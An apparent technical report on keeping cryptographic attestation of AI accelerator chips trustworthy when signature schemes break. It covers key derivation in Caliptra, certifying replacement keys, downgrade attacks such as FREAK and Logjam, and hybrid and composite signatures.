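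Because the KDF doesn't depend on any signature scheme, a chip can use the same secret to make keys for a new scheme. Suppose ML-DSA is broken and the manufacturer releases firmware containing SLH-DSA. The new firmware computes 96 bytes of KDF(S₃, "slhdsa_key") and uses them as the seed for an SLH-DSA key. Nobody has to open the chip or burn a fuse. An attacker who has broken ECDSA and ML-DSA is no closer to finding the new private key, because the old private keys reveal neither S₃ nor anything else derived from it.

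An SLH-DSA key derived from S₃ would change with every firmware update, because S₃ depends on the firmware. Deriving the key from S₀ instead would make it permanent, but the ROM implements only ECDSA and ML-DSA, and it erases S₀ before any replaceable code runs.

Caliptra has a feature that might solve this. The ROM computes a chain of secrets, one for each security version, where K₇ = KDF(K₈), K₆ = KDF(K₇) and so on. Firmware with security version 7 receives K₇, from which it can compute K₆ and everything below, but not K₈. A key made from K₇ would stay the same through ordinary updates, and later firmware could still recover it. If a flaw in version 7 exposed K₇, version 8 would have a secret the attacker couldn't compute. CHIPS Alliance intends the chain for secrets that must survive updates and doesn't describe using it for new signature schemes, but it seems well suited to that.

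New algorithms also get weaker protection. Caliptra's circuits take ECDSA and ML-DSA private keys directly from the vault. They can't do this for SLH-DSA keys, so the new firmware would probably have to hold the private key in working memory, where a software flaw could leak it.

### Who vouches for the new key?

The verifier needs evidence that a new public key came from a genuine chip and not from a forger. The evidence can come from the factory, from a signature by the chip's old key, or from an inspector.

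The factory is the most convenient place to certify a key, because the manufacturer physically has the chip there. Google describes three ways to do it. The manufacturer can generate the secret and its certificate in advance and inject both into the chip. It can run a certificate authority in the factory that certifies whatever public key the chip outputs. Or it can store only a hash of each chip's public key in a secure database and issue certificates on request.

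For algorithm replacement, the database is the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on any signature. If the manufacturer's root algorithm fails, a new root that uses a different algorithm can issue new certificates for every key in the database, and the chips don't need to store them. NVIDIA runs a public web service that supplies its attestation certificates, and a verifier could fetch the new ones in the same way.

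The factory can certify only keys for schemes that the chip can already run. A chip that attests with ML-DSA could also derive an SLH-DSA key during production, and the manufacturer could store that key's hash in case it is needed later. Creating the largest kind of SLH-DSA key takes roughly 280,000 hashes, or about 0.3 seconds on a small engine that computes a million hashes a second. The chip must be able to derive the same key years later, so the key would have to come from a secret that doesn't change when the firmware changes.

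Verifiers also can't rely on factory certificates to expire when their algorithm is broken. Caliptra's identity certificates run to the end of the year 9999, and CHIPS Alliance describes the identity behind them as non-renewable. These certificates will look valid long after ECDSA is broken, so verifiers need their own cut-off date.

If the new scheme was invented after the chip was made, the chip can sign its new public key with its old key, as long as the verifier records the signature before the old algorithm breaks. This takes little work and can be done remotely. Caliptra's pairs of keys give some extra time, because a chip could sign its new public key with both ECDSA and ML-DSA, and a verifier could rely on the ML-DSA signature even if ECDSA had already failed. The permanent identity key can't make these signatures, because the ROM erases it before the new firmware starts. One of the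 firmware-dependent keys would have to sign instead, and the verifier would check the certificates linking that key to the identity.

Once none of the old signatures can be trusted, the remaining option is to visit the chips. An inspector connects directly to each chip, has it generate a new key, and records the public key. Caliptra's procedure for new owners is similar. Because a thief may have copied the chip's secret before delivery, CHIPS Alliance tells owners not to rely on the identity key's signature alone. It advises them to register the chip where a remote attacker can't get between them and the chip, and then to trust only the key they registered.

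An inspector has a harder job than an owner, because the chip's holder may be trying to deceive the inspector. The holder could hide a small computer behind a genuine-looking connector, or load forged firmware that uses a key the holder also knows. The inspector has to check that the firmware is genuine and that the hardware is real, perhaps by giving it a computation that only such a GPU could finish in time. If the firmware check and the attestation signature have both been broken, an inspection can't restore trust in the chip. At five minutes per chip, one inspector would need between four and five years of full-time work to test 100,000 chips, though a team could share the task and test many chips at once.

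A shared secret could make these visits easier or unnecessary. At the factory, the manufacturer could record a second secret for each chip, derived from U. Years later, the chip could use this secret to compute a keyed hash of its new public key, and the manufacturer could repeat the calculation to check it. This check depends only on the hash function, so it would still work if every signature scheme were broken. Caliptra uses a keyed hash at the factory to stop anyone from replacing a chip's public key before it reaches the certificate authority. However, the manufacturer would have to guard a database of secrets for decades, and a thief who copied it could authenticate false keys for any chip.

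The three sources of evidence cover different cases. The factory can prepare chips for algorithms that already exist. Signatures by old keys can introduce later algorithms if there is enough warning before the old ones break, and inspection is the fallback if a break is sudden. Because the next break may come without public warning, a governance agreement should probably secure the right to inspect before anyone needs it.

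### Support in SPDM and TPM

The protocol between chip and verifier must also support the new signatures. NVIDIA's documentation for its switch trays specifies SPDM 1.1, which dates from 2020 and has no post-quantum signatures. SPDM 1.4, published in 2025 by the standards body DMTF, adds ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signing and ML-KEM for exchanging keys. Caliptra can use ECDSA or ML-DSA-87 to sign SPDM messages for other parts of its chip.

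Chips usually handle SPDM in firmware, so moving to version 1.4 can be an ordinary firmware update. The equipment at the other end, which on a switch tray is the management controller, needs updating too. Unless the two ends agree on a private extension, an SPDM session cannot use FN-DSA, or any scheme that NIST has yet to standardise, until DMTF adds it to the protocol.

Version 1.85 of the Trusted Computing Group's TPM 2.0 specification adds ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Since version 2.0, TPMs have derived their main keys from a fixed seed and a template that names the algorithm, so, like DICE, they can make keys for a new scheme from an old secret. But many TPMs are small separate chips, and an older one may lack the memory or speed that the new schemes need.

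A TPM can also be a program running in a protected part of the main processor, which makes it easier to upgrade. *Bringing Post-Quantum TPM 2.0 to the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfTPM* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes one from the software company wolfSSL that supports ML-DSA and ML-KEM. It runs on the Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices, alongside the manufacturer's TPM. This is a good sign that existing hardware can gain post-quantum attestation through software alone, although the Jetson isn't a data-centre GPU. Someone must also certify the added TPM's keys before a remote verifier has reason to trust them.

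### Three designs compared

A designer can make a chip's algorithms replaceable by building several into the silicon, by building in one hash-based check and leaving everything else to firmware, or by reserving fuses for new keys.

| Design | Main costs | What it handles well | What it can't survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several algorithms in silicon | Chip area; more permanent code to test | One built-in algorithm failing, if another is sound and the chip can enforce it | All of them failing; a permanent bug in the shared boot code |
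| One hash-based check, with the rest in firmware | Slower signing; careful handling of one kind of signing key | The failure of any attestation algorithm, even with a replacement nobody had invented | The hash function failing; theft or misuse of the signing key with no spare |
| Spare key slots in fuses | 384 fuses per separate SHA-384 hash; control over who can burn them | A stolen or lost signing key | Failure of the algorithm that the slots' keys use |

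Building several algorithms into silicon takes up little chip area. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to occupy less than a square millimetre, though that figure may predate its ML-DSA circuits. A large GPU measures about 800 square millimetres, so even if Caliptra were three times larger, it would take up under half a percent of the chip. Testing is the bigger burden, because a mistake in ROM is permanent and each scheme adds code that could contain one. The designer also has to guess which algorithms will stay secure. Someone who picked ECDSA and a lattice scheme in 2024 would have chosen two families that researchers now trust less.

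If the ROM checks firmware with a hash-based signature, the designer has to guess less about future algorithms, because a firmware update can add whatever scheme cryptographers favour by then. The weak point is endorsing the new scheme's key, since the ROM can't securely vouch for it once the algorithms it knows have failed. A designer could reduce this problem by having the ROM pass one stable secret to the firmware and by storing a keyed-hash secret at the factory. Losing the firmware-signing key would prevent further updates unless there were spares. Caliptra allows 32 LMS keys for this reason, and CHIPS Alliance advises manufacturers to create them in several signing devices in different parts of the world. Each key can sign 32,768 times, so a manufacturer is unlikely to run out of signatures.

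A spare key slot helps a chip change algorithms only if the ROM already contains the new algorithm, because the slot holds only the hash of a key. If ECDSA were broken, ten spare slots for ECDSA keys would be useless. Anyone who can fill an empty slot can add their own trust anchor, so the chip has to check each request to fill one. If it does so with the old algorithm, the slots have to be filled before that algorithm is broken. Caliptra avoids empty slots by storing a single hash of the complete key lists in fuses. This covers up to 36 keys with 384 fuses, plus 36 fuses for revocation, whereas separate slots would take 13,824 fuses. But the manufacturer has to create every key before making the chip and keep the unused private keys safe for as long as the chip is in service.

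A slot would be more powerful if it held the hash of a small program. The ROM could load a new signature checker from ordinary storage, confirm that it matched the fused hash, and run it. Some chips already reserve fuses for patching their boot code. With such a slot, a chip could replace even its firmware check, which none of the three designs can do by itself. But a holder who burned the slot's fuses first could permanently install a checker that accepted everything.

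Caliptra 2.1 with LMS combines parts of all three designs. It has two independent checks in ROM, one of them hash-based, and spare keys for each. For firmware, that is close to the best possible with today's standards. Its attestation is less durable because the permanent identity keys use only ECDSA and ML-DSA. If both were broken, the manufacturer could still deliver trustworthy firmware with a new scheme, but the verifier would need factory records or a visit to connect the new keys to the old chips.

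## How does supporting several algorithms let the weakest one decide?

A Caliptra 2.0 chip has identity keys for both ECDSA and ML-DSA, so a verifier has to decide whether to accept an attestation that carries only one of the two signatures. Accepting it is convenient because older chips can sign only with ECDSA, and the verifier can then check both old and new chips. Under this accept-any rule, an attestation passes if it has one valid signature by any scheme on the verifier's list.

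The rule also helps a forger, who can attack whichever scheme on the list is weakest. Someone who has broken ECDSA can sign false measurements in a chip's name and leave out the ML-DSA signature. Even if the chip's ML-DSA key is secure, the verifier will accept the forgery because it doesn't require an ML-DSA signature.

### How much risk each scheme adds

Suppose a verifier accepts three schemes, and each independently has a 5% chance of breaking within ten years. The chance that all three survive is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the chance that forgery becomes possible is about 14%, nearly three times the risk of accepting a single scheme. With ten such schemes, that chance would be 40%.

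Real schemes don't fail independently. Shor's algorithm would break both ECDSA and RSA, and a better attack on structured lattices might break both ML-DSA and FN-DSA. This overlap lowers the chance that at least one scheme breaks, but never below the risk of the weakest scheme alone. If three schemes each have a 5% chance of breaking in a given decade, the chance that at least one breaks is 5% if they always fail together and 15% if no two ever fail in the same decade.

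The schemes are also unlikely to be equally strong. If, to use invented numbers, ECDSA had a 40% chance of breaking, ML-DSA 5% and SLH-DSA 1%, a verifier that accepts any of them would face a risk of about 44%. Dropping ECDSA would cut that to about 6%, while dropping SLH-DSA, the safest of the three, would barely change it. Adding a strong scheme therefore doesn't improve security until the verifier stops accepting a weak one.

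These figures hold only if the verifier keeps accepting a scheme after it breaks. A verifier that learned of a break at once and dropped the scheme the next day would be exposed for only a day. But an attacker who found a break could exploit it for as long as it stayed secret.

### FREAK and Logjam

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, has had this problem on a large scale. When a browser connects to a server, it sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s, US export rules limited software sold abroad to weak cryptography, including RSA keys of at most 512 bits, so servers had to support both weak and strong options. The industry deprecated the weak options in 2000, according to *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska et al., 2016), but many servers still accepted them fifteen years later.

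FREAK, which researchers announced in March 2015, downgraded connections from ordinary RSA, typically 2,048 bits, to 512-bit RSA. *Attack of the week* (2015) explains the steps:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA.
2. An attacker who controls the network between the two changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its long-term key.
4. The browser should refuse, because it never asked for a weak key, but a bug makes it accept.
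5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, recovers the connection's secret, and can read and change everything that follows.

Factoring one weak key took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing. A common type of web server made one such key at startup and reused it until it shut down, so an attacker could factor the key once, in advance, and then break every connection they could intercept.

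Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that accepted export-grade RSA. They found it on 36.7% of the roughly 14 million HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trusted, and on 9.6% of those at the million most popular domain names. About a week later, the share had fallen to 6.5% in the first group but only to 8.5% at the popular domains. This is probably because most of the affected servers in the first group belonged to a few content delivery networks, which run websites for many customers and could change them all at once. The many separate operators of popular sites moved more slowly. AI chip attestation is probably closer to the content delivery networks, since NVIDIA already runs a central service for checking attestations.

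Logjam, which followed in May, attacked Diffie-Hellman, a method for two parties to create a shared secret from numbers they exchange in the open. It moved connections from primes of 1,024 bits or more to 512-bit ones. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the top million domains (roughly 45,000) were vulnerable, as were 3.4% of all servers with browser-trusted certificates. Most vulnerable servers shared the same two primes. After a week of preparation for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

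The browsers in this case were following the protocol. The server signed its prime and its half of the exchange, but the signature didn't cover the name of the option it had chosen. The attacker could ask the server for the export-grade option, change the name in the reply back to ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and pass on the signed numbers untouched. The browser then received a valid signature on an unusually short prime, and at the time many programs accepted a prime of any length.

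TLS had a check for tampering, but it failed to detect either attack because it relied on the algorithm the attacker had chosen. At the end of the negotiation, each side sent a code computed from all the messages so far and the new shared secret, so that any tampering would produce a mismatch. By then, the attacker had exploited the weak algorithm to find the secret and could forge the codes.

The SLOTH attack is more relevant to attestation because it downgraded signatures. Bhargavan's *no more downgrades* lists it as a move from RSA with the hash function SHA-256 to RSA with MD5. The Flame malware had used MD5 collisions to forge a certificate years earlier.

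### How TLS 1.3 responded

Browsers responded to Logjam by refusing short primes, and Chrome eventually dropped the form of Diffie-Hellman that Logjam attacked. The designers of TLS 1.3, then in development, removed the kind of RSA key exchange that FREAK had attacked. They also had the server sign the whole negotiation, including the browser's original list of algorithms and the server's choice, so an attacker who altered either would invalidate the signature.

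That left the older versions of TLS, which most browsers and servers continued to support. An attacker could change a browser's request to make it look as if the browser supported only TLS 1.2, and then use Logjam. Bhargavan and colleagues worked out a remedy with the TLS 1.3 designers. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but receives a request for an older version puts a warning in the random number it sends back. *On Downgrade Attacks in the TLS Protocol* (Alashwali, 2016) describes the version in a draft of the standard, where the last eight bytes of the number take a fixed value and the first seven of them spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. If a browser that asked for TLS 1.3 receives this value, it ends the connection because someone has tampered with its request. The attacker can't remove the warning, because even in TLS 1.2 the server's signature covers the random number.

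The standard also shortens the list of algorithms. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a revised edition that the IETF published in July 2026, forbids signatures that use MD5 or the old DSA scheme. It allows SHA-1 in certificates only for compatibility, and a browser that offers SHA-1 must list it last. A companion document, IETF's *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (2026), makes TLS 1.3 the minimum version for new designs, so they have no older version to fall back to.

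### What downgrade resilience means

Bhargavan and colleagues drew on these attacks to define downgrade resilience. Each party starts with a configuration, which lists the algorithms it supports in order of preference. If nobody interferes, two configurations c₁ and c₂ lead to a particular choice, Nego(c₁, c₂). A protocol is downgrade-resilient if two honest parties who complete a connection always end up with Nego(c₁, c₂), whatever an attacker does to the messages between them.

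They also require that a party never uses anything it has switched off. FREAK violated this requirement, since browsers accepted keys they hadn't offered to accept. Logjam violated the main definition. TLS up to version 1.2 doesn't meet that definition in general. The researchers proved that SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, does meet it when both sides authenticate with public keys. In SSH, each side signs all the messages that determine the choice.

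A protocol with this property can support weak algorithms fairly safely. An attacker can't make the parties use a weak algorithm they would never choose without interference, and one careful party can protect another that still has dangerous options enabled. This is the best argument for keeping old algorithms available during a transition.

However, the guarantee has conditions that are important for attestation. If both parties enable a completely insecure option, no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from making them use it. The proof for SSH also assumes that every signature algorithm a party accepts is strong. A well-designed protocol can therefore include a weak encryption option without harm, but accepting a weak signature algorithm removes the protection for all the other options.

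The definition also concerns two honest parties with an attacker in between. When an attestation is forged, the other party may be the attacker, using a laptop and a computed private key with no chip involved. The attacker can follow every step of a downgrade-resilient protocol while posing as an old chip that supports only ECDSA.

### Three ways back to an old algorithm

In attestation, an old algorithm can return through the negotiation between verifier and chip, through older firmware, or through an old certificate chain.

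The negotiation usually passes through equipment that the chip's holder controls. The holder can delete ML-DSA from the verifier's list of acceptable algorithms, or from the chip's list of supported ones, so that the chip and verifier use ECDSA instead. Retrying with a weaker algorithm after a failure is just as risky. Some TLS programs used to try the newest version and fall back to an older one if the connection failed, so an attacker only had to block the first attempt. A verifier that requested ML-DSA but accepted ECDSA after a timeout would have the same weakness. The safest design has no negotiation. The verifier checks its register for the algorithm that the chip should use and accepts nothing else.

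The holder can also make the chip support only ECDSA, without altering any messages, by reinstalling firmware that predates ML-DSA support. The chip then reports its capabilities correctly, so a signature over the negotiation doesn't reveal the downgrade. The version counter in the fuses prevents this if someone has raised it above the old release's version.

Rollback does the most damage where the chip itself checks signatures, as in offline licensing. If new firmware accepts only licences signed with ML-DSA but old firmware accepts ECDSA, a holder who reinstalls the old firmware restores the old rule and can then use forged licences. No remote verifier is involved, so only the chip can block this.

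The old certificate chain is the easiest of the three to miss. A verifier may require ML-DSA for the attestation itself but still trust the manufacturer's old ECDSA root. A forger who has computed the root's private key can then generate an ML-DSA key pair on a laptop and issue an ECDSA-signed certificate for it. The forged report carries a real ML-DSA signature, so it satisfies the verifier's rule even though the chip doesn't exist.

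A minimum rule therefore has to cover every signature in the chain. On an H100, these are the signatures on the four certificates below the root and the one on the report. The TLS standard lets a browser list acceptable algorithms for certificates separately from those for the signature made during the handshake, and a verifier's policy could likewise have separate lists for certificates and the report. The root's key also has to belong to a sound scheme, since it signs the next certificate down.

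Removing an old root is hard. Barker and colleagues note that people often expect the signature on a certificate authority's certificate to last for decades. Verifiers that rely on that authority can't drop the algorithm without rejecting every certificate the authority has issued with it. A manufacturer might introduce a new ML-DSA root by having the old ECDSA root vouch for it. That works if verifiers store the new root while ECDSA is still secure and then delete the old one. If they keep the old root to continue confirming the new one, a forger can use it to introduce their own root once ECDSA is broken.

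### Why signing the list isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to have the chip sign the list of algorithms along with its measurements, as TLS 1.3 does with its negotiation. With a sound signature scheme, this works:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and a list, "ML-DSA, ECDSA".
2. The holder's equipment deletes ML-DSA from the list before it reaches the chip.
3. The chip signs the nonce, its measurements and the list it received, using ECDSA.
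4. The verifier compares the signed list with the one it sent, sees that ML-DSA is missing, and rejects the answer.

Now suppose the holder can forge ECDSA signatures. The holder discards the chip's answer and signs a new one containing the original list and a statement that the chip supports only ECDSA. The two lists match in step 4, and the verifier accepts. The signature fails to protect the choice of algorithm because it is made with the algorithm the holder chose.

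Alashwali worked through the equivalent attack on TLS 1.3. An attacker who has the server's signing key can remove the "DOWNGRD" warning from the random number, sign the altered number, and move the connection to TLS 1.2 with 512-bit Diffie-Hellman. The browser and the server end up with different secrets because they have seen different random numbers, but the attacker knows both secrets and can pass messages between the two sides. The attack succeeds even though each of the defences that had stopped Logjam works as designed.

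Barker and colleagues advise protecting a negotiation with an algorithm at least as strong as the strongest option being negotiated. For attestation, the chip would have to sign the list of algorithms it supports with ML-DSA, even when it then attests with ECDSA. But a forger can claim that the chip has no ML-DSA key. To rule that out, the verifier has to reject any answer without an ML-DSA signature. It then no longer accepts ECDSA alone, so the list no longer matters.

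The verifier could instead sign its own request with ML-DSA, so the chip could detect any change the holder made. This is useful while ECDSA is secure, because it keeps a real chip from using the weaker scheme by mistake. It doesn't help against a forger who never passes the request to a chip.

### Refusal by the verifier or the chip

To protect against a broken signature scheme, whoever checks the signature must refuse to accept it. Requiring several valid signatures at once is also a refusal, since an attestation with only one is rejected. A verifier can refuse a scheme through a minimum policy, a setting that lists the schemes it accepts and rejects all others. A chip can refuse a scheme through permanent retirement, in which someone burns a fuse so that the boot memory or firmware never accepts that scheme again.

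| | Minimum policy at the verifier | Retirement in the chip's fuses |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures it covers | Attestations, certificates, reference values | Firmware updates, licences |
| Effect on a forger who has no chip | Stops them | None |
| Who has to act | Every verifier | Someone with authority to burn fuses, on every chip |
| Time needed | Hours or days | As long as it takes to reach the chips |
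| Correcting a mistake | Change the setting | Impossible |
| Likeliest failure | An exception for old chips | A holder who keeps chips offline |

Retiring ECDSA in a chip's fuses and rejecting it at the verifier prevent different attacks, so neither can replace the other. Once the fuses retire ECDSA, the chip will stop making ECDSA signatures, but someone who has computed its private key can still make them elsewhere, and only the verifier can reject those. But even a strict verifier can't stop a chip in a hostile country from loading firmware with a forged signature.

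Being able to reverse a minimum policy is useful when the evidence is uncertain. During the false alarm about lattices in August 2026, for example, a cautious verifier could have stopped accepting ML-DSA and then started accepting it again. But if the policy is reversible, a government or a large customer can press the verifier to relax it. Fuses protect much better against such pressure, and against a holder who later gains control of the chip's software.

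Differences between verifiers' policies can also let forged attestations through. If an export-control agency rejects ECDSA but a cloud auditor still accepts it, a smuggler can get a forged attestation past the auditor and show the auditor's approval to others. If verifiers agreed to recognise each other's checks, the group would be only as strict as its most lenient member, just as a verifier using the accept-any rule is only as secure as the weakest algorithm it accepts.

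Attackers could also misuse permanent retirement. If a chip accepted retirement orders signed with ECDSA, anyone who broke ECDSA could order it to retire ML-DSA, leaving only the broken scheme. A safer chip would require the order to be signed with the strongest scheme it supports, which for firmware would naturally be the hash-based one. It would also refuse to retire its last remaining scheme.

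### The chips that only know the old algorithm

Once verifiers stop accepting ECDSA, a chip that can sign only with ECDSA can no longer prove anything to them, even if it is genuine and its holder has followed every rule. The signing components on NVIDIA's GB200 switch trays, for example, can sign only with ECDSA.

Bad algorithms have stayed in use on the internet for the same reason. Barker and colleagues report that software developers hesitate to remove disallowed algorithms, and server administrators hesitate to switch them off, because some users might no longer be able to connect. They say social pressure is often needed, and give the example of the RC4 cipher, which browsers supported until the engineer Andrei Popov led an effort to end its use. Some browsers compromised by still accepting a disallowed algorithm but warning the user.

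How much attestation evidence a verifier loses by refusing an algorithm depends on whether the algorithm has already been broken. If 30,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 support only ECDSA, refusing it while it is still secure discards good evidence about those 30,000. Once someone can forge ECDSA signatures, refusing them loses almost nothing, because the 30,000 attestations could be forgeries, and continuing to accept them would put the other 70,000 in doubt as well. The decision is hardest when the verifier's operator suspects a break but can't confirm it.

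With a register of chips, the verifier can allow ECDSA only for the 30,000 listed chips that have nothing better and require ML-DSA from the rest. Someone who broke ECDSA could then impersonate the old chips but not the new ones. The exception would have to name individual chips, because if it covered a whole model, a forger could claim to be another chip of that model.

The verifier also has to decide how to treat chips it can no longer check. If these chips are exempt, a holder gains by keeping old hardware, refusing updates, or reporting new chips as old ones. If they count as violations, an honest holder is penalized because someone else found a way to break the algorithm. Counting them as unverified until an inspector has seen them avoids both problems but requires more inspections.

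## Does requiring several signatures at once solve the problem?

A verifier can replace the accept-any rule with an accept-all rule, which requires a valid signature from every scheme on its list. Under this rule, someone who has computed a chip's ECDSA key still can't pass, because they also need an ML-DSA signature on the same nonce and measurements. Cryptographers call such a set of signatures a hybrid signature, or sometimes a dual signature. Caliptra's ROM already checks firmware this way.

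### One chance in 400, if the schemes are unrelated

If two signature schemes each have an independent 5% chance of being broken within ten years, the chance that both are broken is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That is the risk when both signatures are required, compared with 9.75% when a signature from either scheme is accepted. Requiring a third scheme of the same strength lowers the risk to one in 8,000. Adding even a weak scheme helps. With invented figures of 40% for ECDSA and 5% for ML-DSA, requiring both lowers the risk from 5% for ML-DSA alone to 2%.

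Five percent may be too optimistic for a new scheme. *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, an IETF document by Bindel, Hale and colleagues, cites research showing that attacks published by 2023 had broken 48% of the first-round proposals in NIST's post-quantum competition and 36% of those NIST selected for the second round. If two independent schemes each had a 36% chance of failure, both would fail 13% of the time. Finished standards have survived more review than those second-round proposals, but a national scheme just selected through its own competition might not have.

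Multiplying the risks is valid only if the schemes fail for unrelated reasons. ECDSA and RSA don't, because Shor's algorithm breaks both. Requiring both would protect a verifier only until someone built a quantum computer large enough to break the harder of the two. A single advance could also break two lattice schemes. For example, ML-DSA and FN-DSA might each have a 5% chance of breaking, with 4 of those 5 percentage points coming from one possible advance against structured lattices. The chance that both break would then be about 4%, hardly better than the 5% for one alone.

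ECDSA and ML-DSA make a better pair because they rest on different mathematics, but the same AI systems can now search for attacks on both. News of Anthropic's lattice results and of the undisclosed weaknesses in older cryptography came out within three days of each other. A large improvement in AI mathematics would raise the risk to every scheme at once, so 0.25% is probably too low an estimate even for a well-chosen pair. Forging an attestation would still require two separate discoveries.

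### Stripping one signature off

The simplest hybrid places two ordinary signatures side by side. An attacker can easily remove one and present the rest as complete, which is called a stripping attack. IETF's *PQ Composite ML-DSA* (2024), an early draft of the standard for pairing ML-DSA with older schemes, defines such an attack as an undetected downgrade to whichever subset of the algorithms the attacker chooses.

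The chip's holder can delete the ML-DSA signature from an attestation and submit the rest. A verifier that requires every signature will reject it, but a more lenient one, such as a cloud auditor whose older software checks only ECDSA, will accept it. This does little harm while ECDSA is secure, since the measurements are still real. Once the holder can forge ECDSA signatures, however, the ML-DSA key gives that auditor no protection.

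Separate certificates allow a related attack. A smuggler who has broken ECDSA could keep one genuine chip in a permitted country. When the verifier challenges any of 100 missing chips, the smuggler would forge that chip's ECDSA signature and have the genuine chip supply the ML-DSA one. Both signatures would be valid, so a verifier that never checked whether the two keys belonged to the same chip would count all 100 missing chips as present.

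### Binding the signatures together

A composite signature packages two signatures as if they came from a single scheme, with one combined public key. Designers can bind the parts in the message, the certificate or the signature itself.

The chip can bind the signatures together by adding a label that names the combination to the message before signing, so each signature covers the label as well as the nonce and measurements. IETF's *Composite ML-DSA* (2024) uses a label of this kind. If someone strips off the ML-DSA signature, the label is evidence that it was once there. Bindel and colleagues call this weak non-separability, because the remaining signature still verifies and the receiver has to notice the label. The label doesn't protect against a forger who has broken ECDSA, because they can make a new signature without it.

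Putting both public keys in one certificate is stronger, because it establishes that neither key is valid alone and prevents the smuggler from combining keys from different chips. As with a minimum policy, this protection requires both signatures on every certificate up to the root. A register that lists both keys under one serial number would provide much the same protection.

The third method merges the two signing procedures. ML-DSA gets its challenge c by hashing the message with a value computed from a fresh secret, called a commitment, and some elliptic-curve schemes do the same. A fused signature makes both commitments first and hashes them together with the message:

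c = H(commitment₁ ‖ commitment₂ ‖ H(message))

The signer then answers the single challenge c under both schemes. Neither half can pass an ordinary check, because its challenge depends on the other half's commitment. Bindel and colleagues call this strong non-separability. Some fused designs also force the verifier to check both halves at once. This could help a chip that checks firmware, since a hostile holder might otherwise disturb its power supply at the right moment to make it skip the second check. But fused signatures change how each scheme works internally, so they may need separate approval, and circuits built for standard ML-DSA or ECDSA probably couldn't produce them.

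With the first two methods, the chip should also keep separate keys for hybrid and single signatures. If it uses the same ECDSA key for both, an attacker could pass off the ECDSA half of a hybrid signature as an ordinary signature in an unrelated system. A chip that derives its keys from a stored secret can easily produce separate ones. A later proposal to the IETF would add a value computed from the whole composite key, to prevent forgeries that move a signature from one composite key to another.

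Requiring several signatures doesn't work with verifiers that can't check the new scheme. An old verifier can process a hybrid signature by ignoring the half it can't check, but it is then only as secure as the half it does check. Bindel and colleagues conclude that a verifier relying on this kind of backward compatibility can't also have the protection of both schemes.

The IETF's steering group approved composite ML-DSA for X.509, the usual certificate format, in April 2026, according to IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026). Many participants wanted fewer combinations, but each one had supporters. IETF's *Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* lists 18, including ML-DSA-87 with ECDSA P-384, the two schemes in Caliptra's circuits. All 18 pair ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic curve, so once a large quantum computer exists, each will be only as strong as ML-DSA. A chip that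 has to survive both a quantum computer and a break of structured lattices needs a pair that the standard doesn't include, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

### Bytes, silicon and code

The table shows the total sizes of the keys and signatures. The first report includes a chain of five certificates, and later reports contain only the new signatures. The last two columns hold only if the attacker has no other way to forge a signature.

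| Required signatures | First report (bytes) | Later reports (bytes) | Secure after a lattice break? | Secure against a quantum computer as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-87 | 40,722 | 4,627 | No | No |
| ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA P-384 | 41,778 | 4,723 | Yes | No |
| ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-128s | 88,018 | 12,483 | Yes | Yes |

Adding ECDSA to ML-DSA increases the data by less than 3%. Adding SLH-DSA roughly doubles the size of the first report. But if 100,000 chips reported every minute, the later reports would total only about 21 megabytes a second across the fleet.

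Requiring several signatures also takes little extra silicon on a chip like Caliptra that already has both ECDSA and ML-DSA circuits. SLH-DSA needs only a hash engine but signs slowly, so a verifier might ask for an ML-DSA signature every minute and add an SLH-DSA signature once an hour. Someone who had broken ML-DSA could then forge the signatures in between, but would need the real chip back every hour.

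Certificates are more awkward because a composite certificate fixes the pair of schemes, so dropping ECDSA later means issuing new certificates. With separate certificates, the verifier can stop requiring the ECDSA one. John Preuß Mattsson, a cryptographer at the telecoms company Ericsson, says regulations make it essential to be able to remove the older scheme, and concludes that composites are unsuitable as long-term trust anchors. This is a serious problem for a chip whose root certificate has to last 15 years, but it doesn't apply to requiring two separate signatures.

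A composite can also lose a property that one of its parts had. If (r, s) is a valid ECDSA signature, so is (r, n − s), because negating s turns the verifier's point kG into −kG, which has the same x-coordinate. Anyone with one valid signature can therefore make a second one for the same message without the private key. ML-DSA is designed to prevent this, but a composite containing ECDSA doesn't. This hardly matters in a live check, since the nonce and measurements stay the same, but an archive that identified records by their signatures might count one attestation twice.

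The biggest drawback of requiring several signatures may be the added code. Preuß Mattsson reports that Ericsson found major flaws in two hybrid signature products that suppliers tried to sell it, and that both were only as secure as their weakest component. Even if every signature scheme is sound, a programmer who writes "or" where the rule says "and" makes the verifier accept a report with only one valid signature. Genuine attestations still pass, so to catch the error, testers have to give the verifier reports with one bad signature and confirm that it rejects them.

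### A broken scheme and a faulty signer

Under accept-all, a mathematical attack on ECDSA isn't enough to forge an attestation, because the forger still can't make a valid ML-DSA signature. Genuine chips can still make both signatures, so they still pass. An uncertain report of a break therefore doesn't force a verifier to drop ECDSA or reject these chips while it adds a replacement scheme. The verifier still needs the replacement, because if the break is real, only ML-DSA prevents forgery.

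Requiring two signatures also makes an honest chip more likely to be rejected, because a fault in either signer is enough. If the ML-DSA circuit fails or an LMS key runs out of leaves, the chip can make only one valid signature, and the verifier rejects the chip. If one signer in 1,000 fails permanently during a chip's life, about 100 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would be rejected with one required signature and about 200 with two. Occasional faults are easier to handle. One ML-DSA library sometimes produced signatures that didn't follow the standard, and a verifier could deal with such an error by sending a new challenge.

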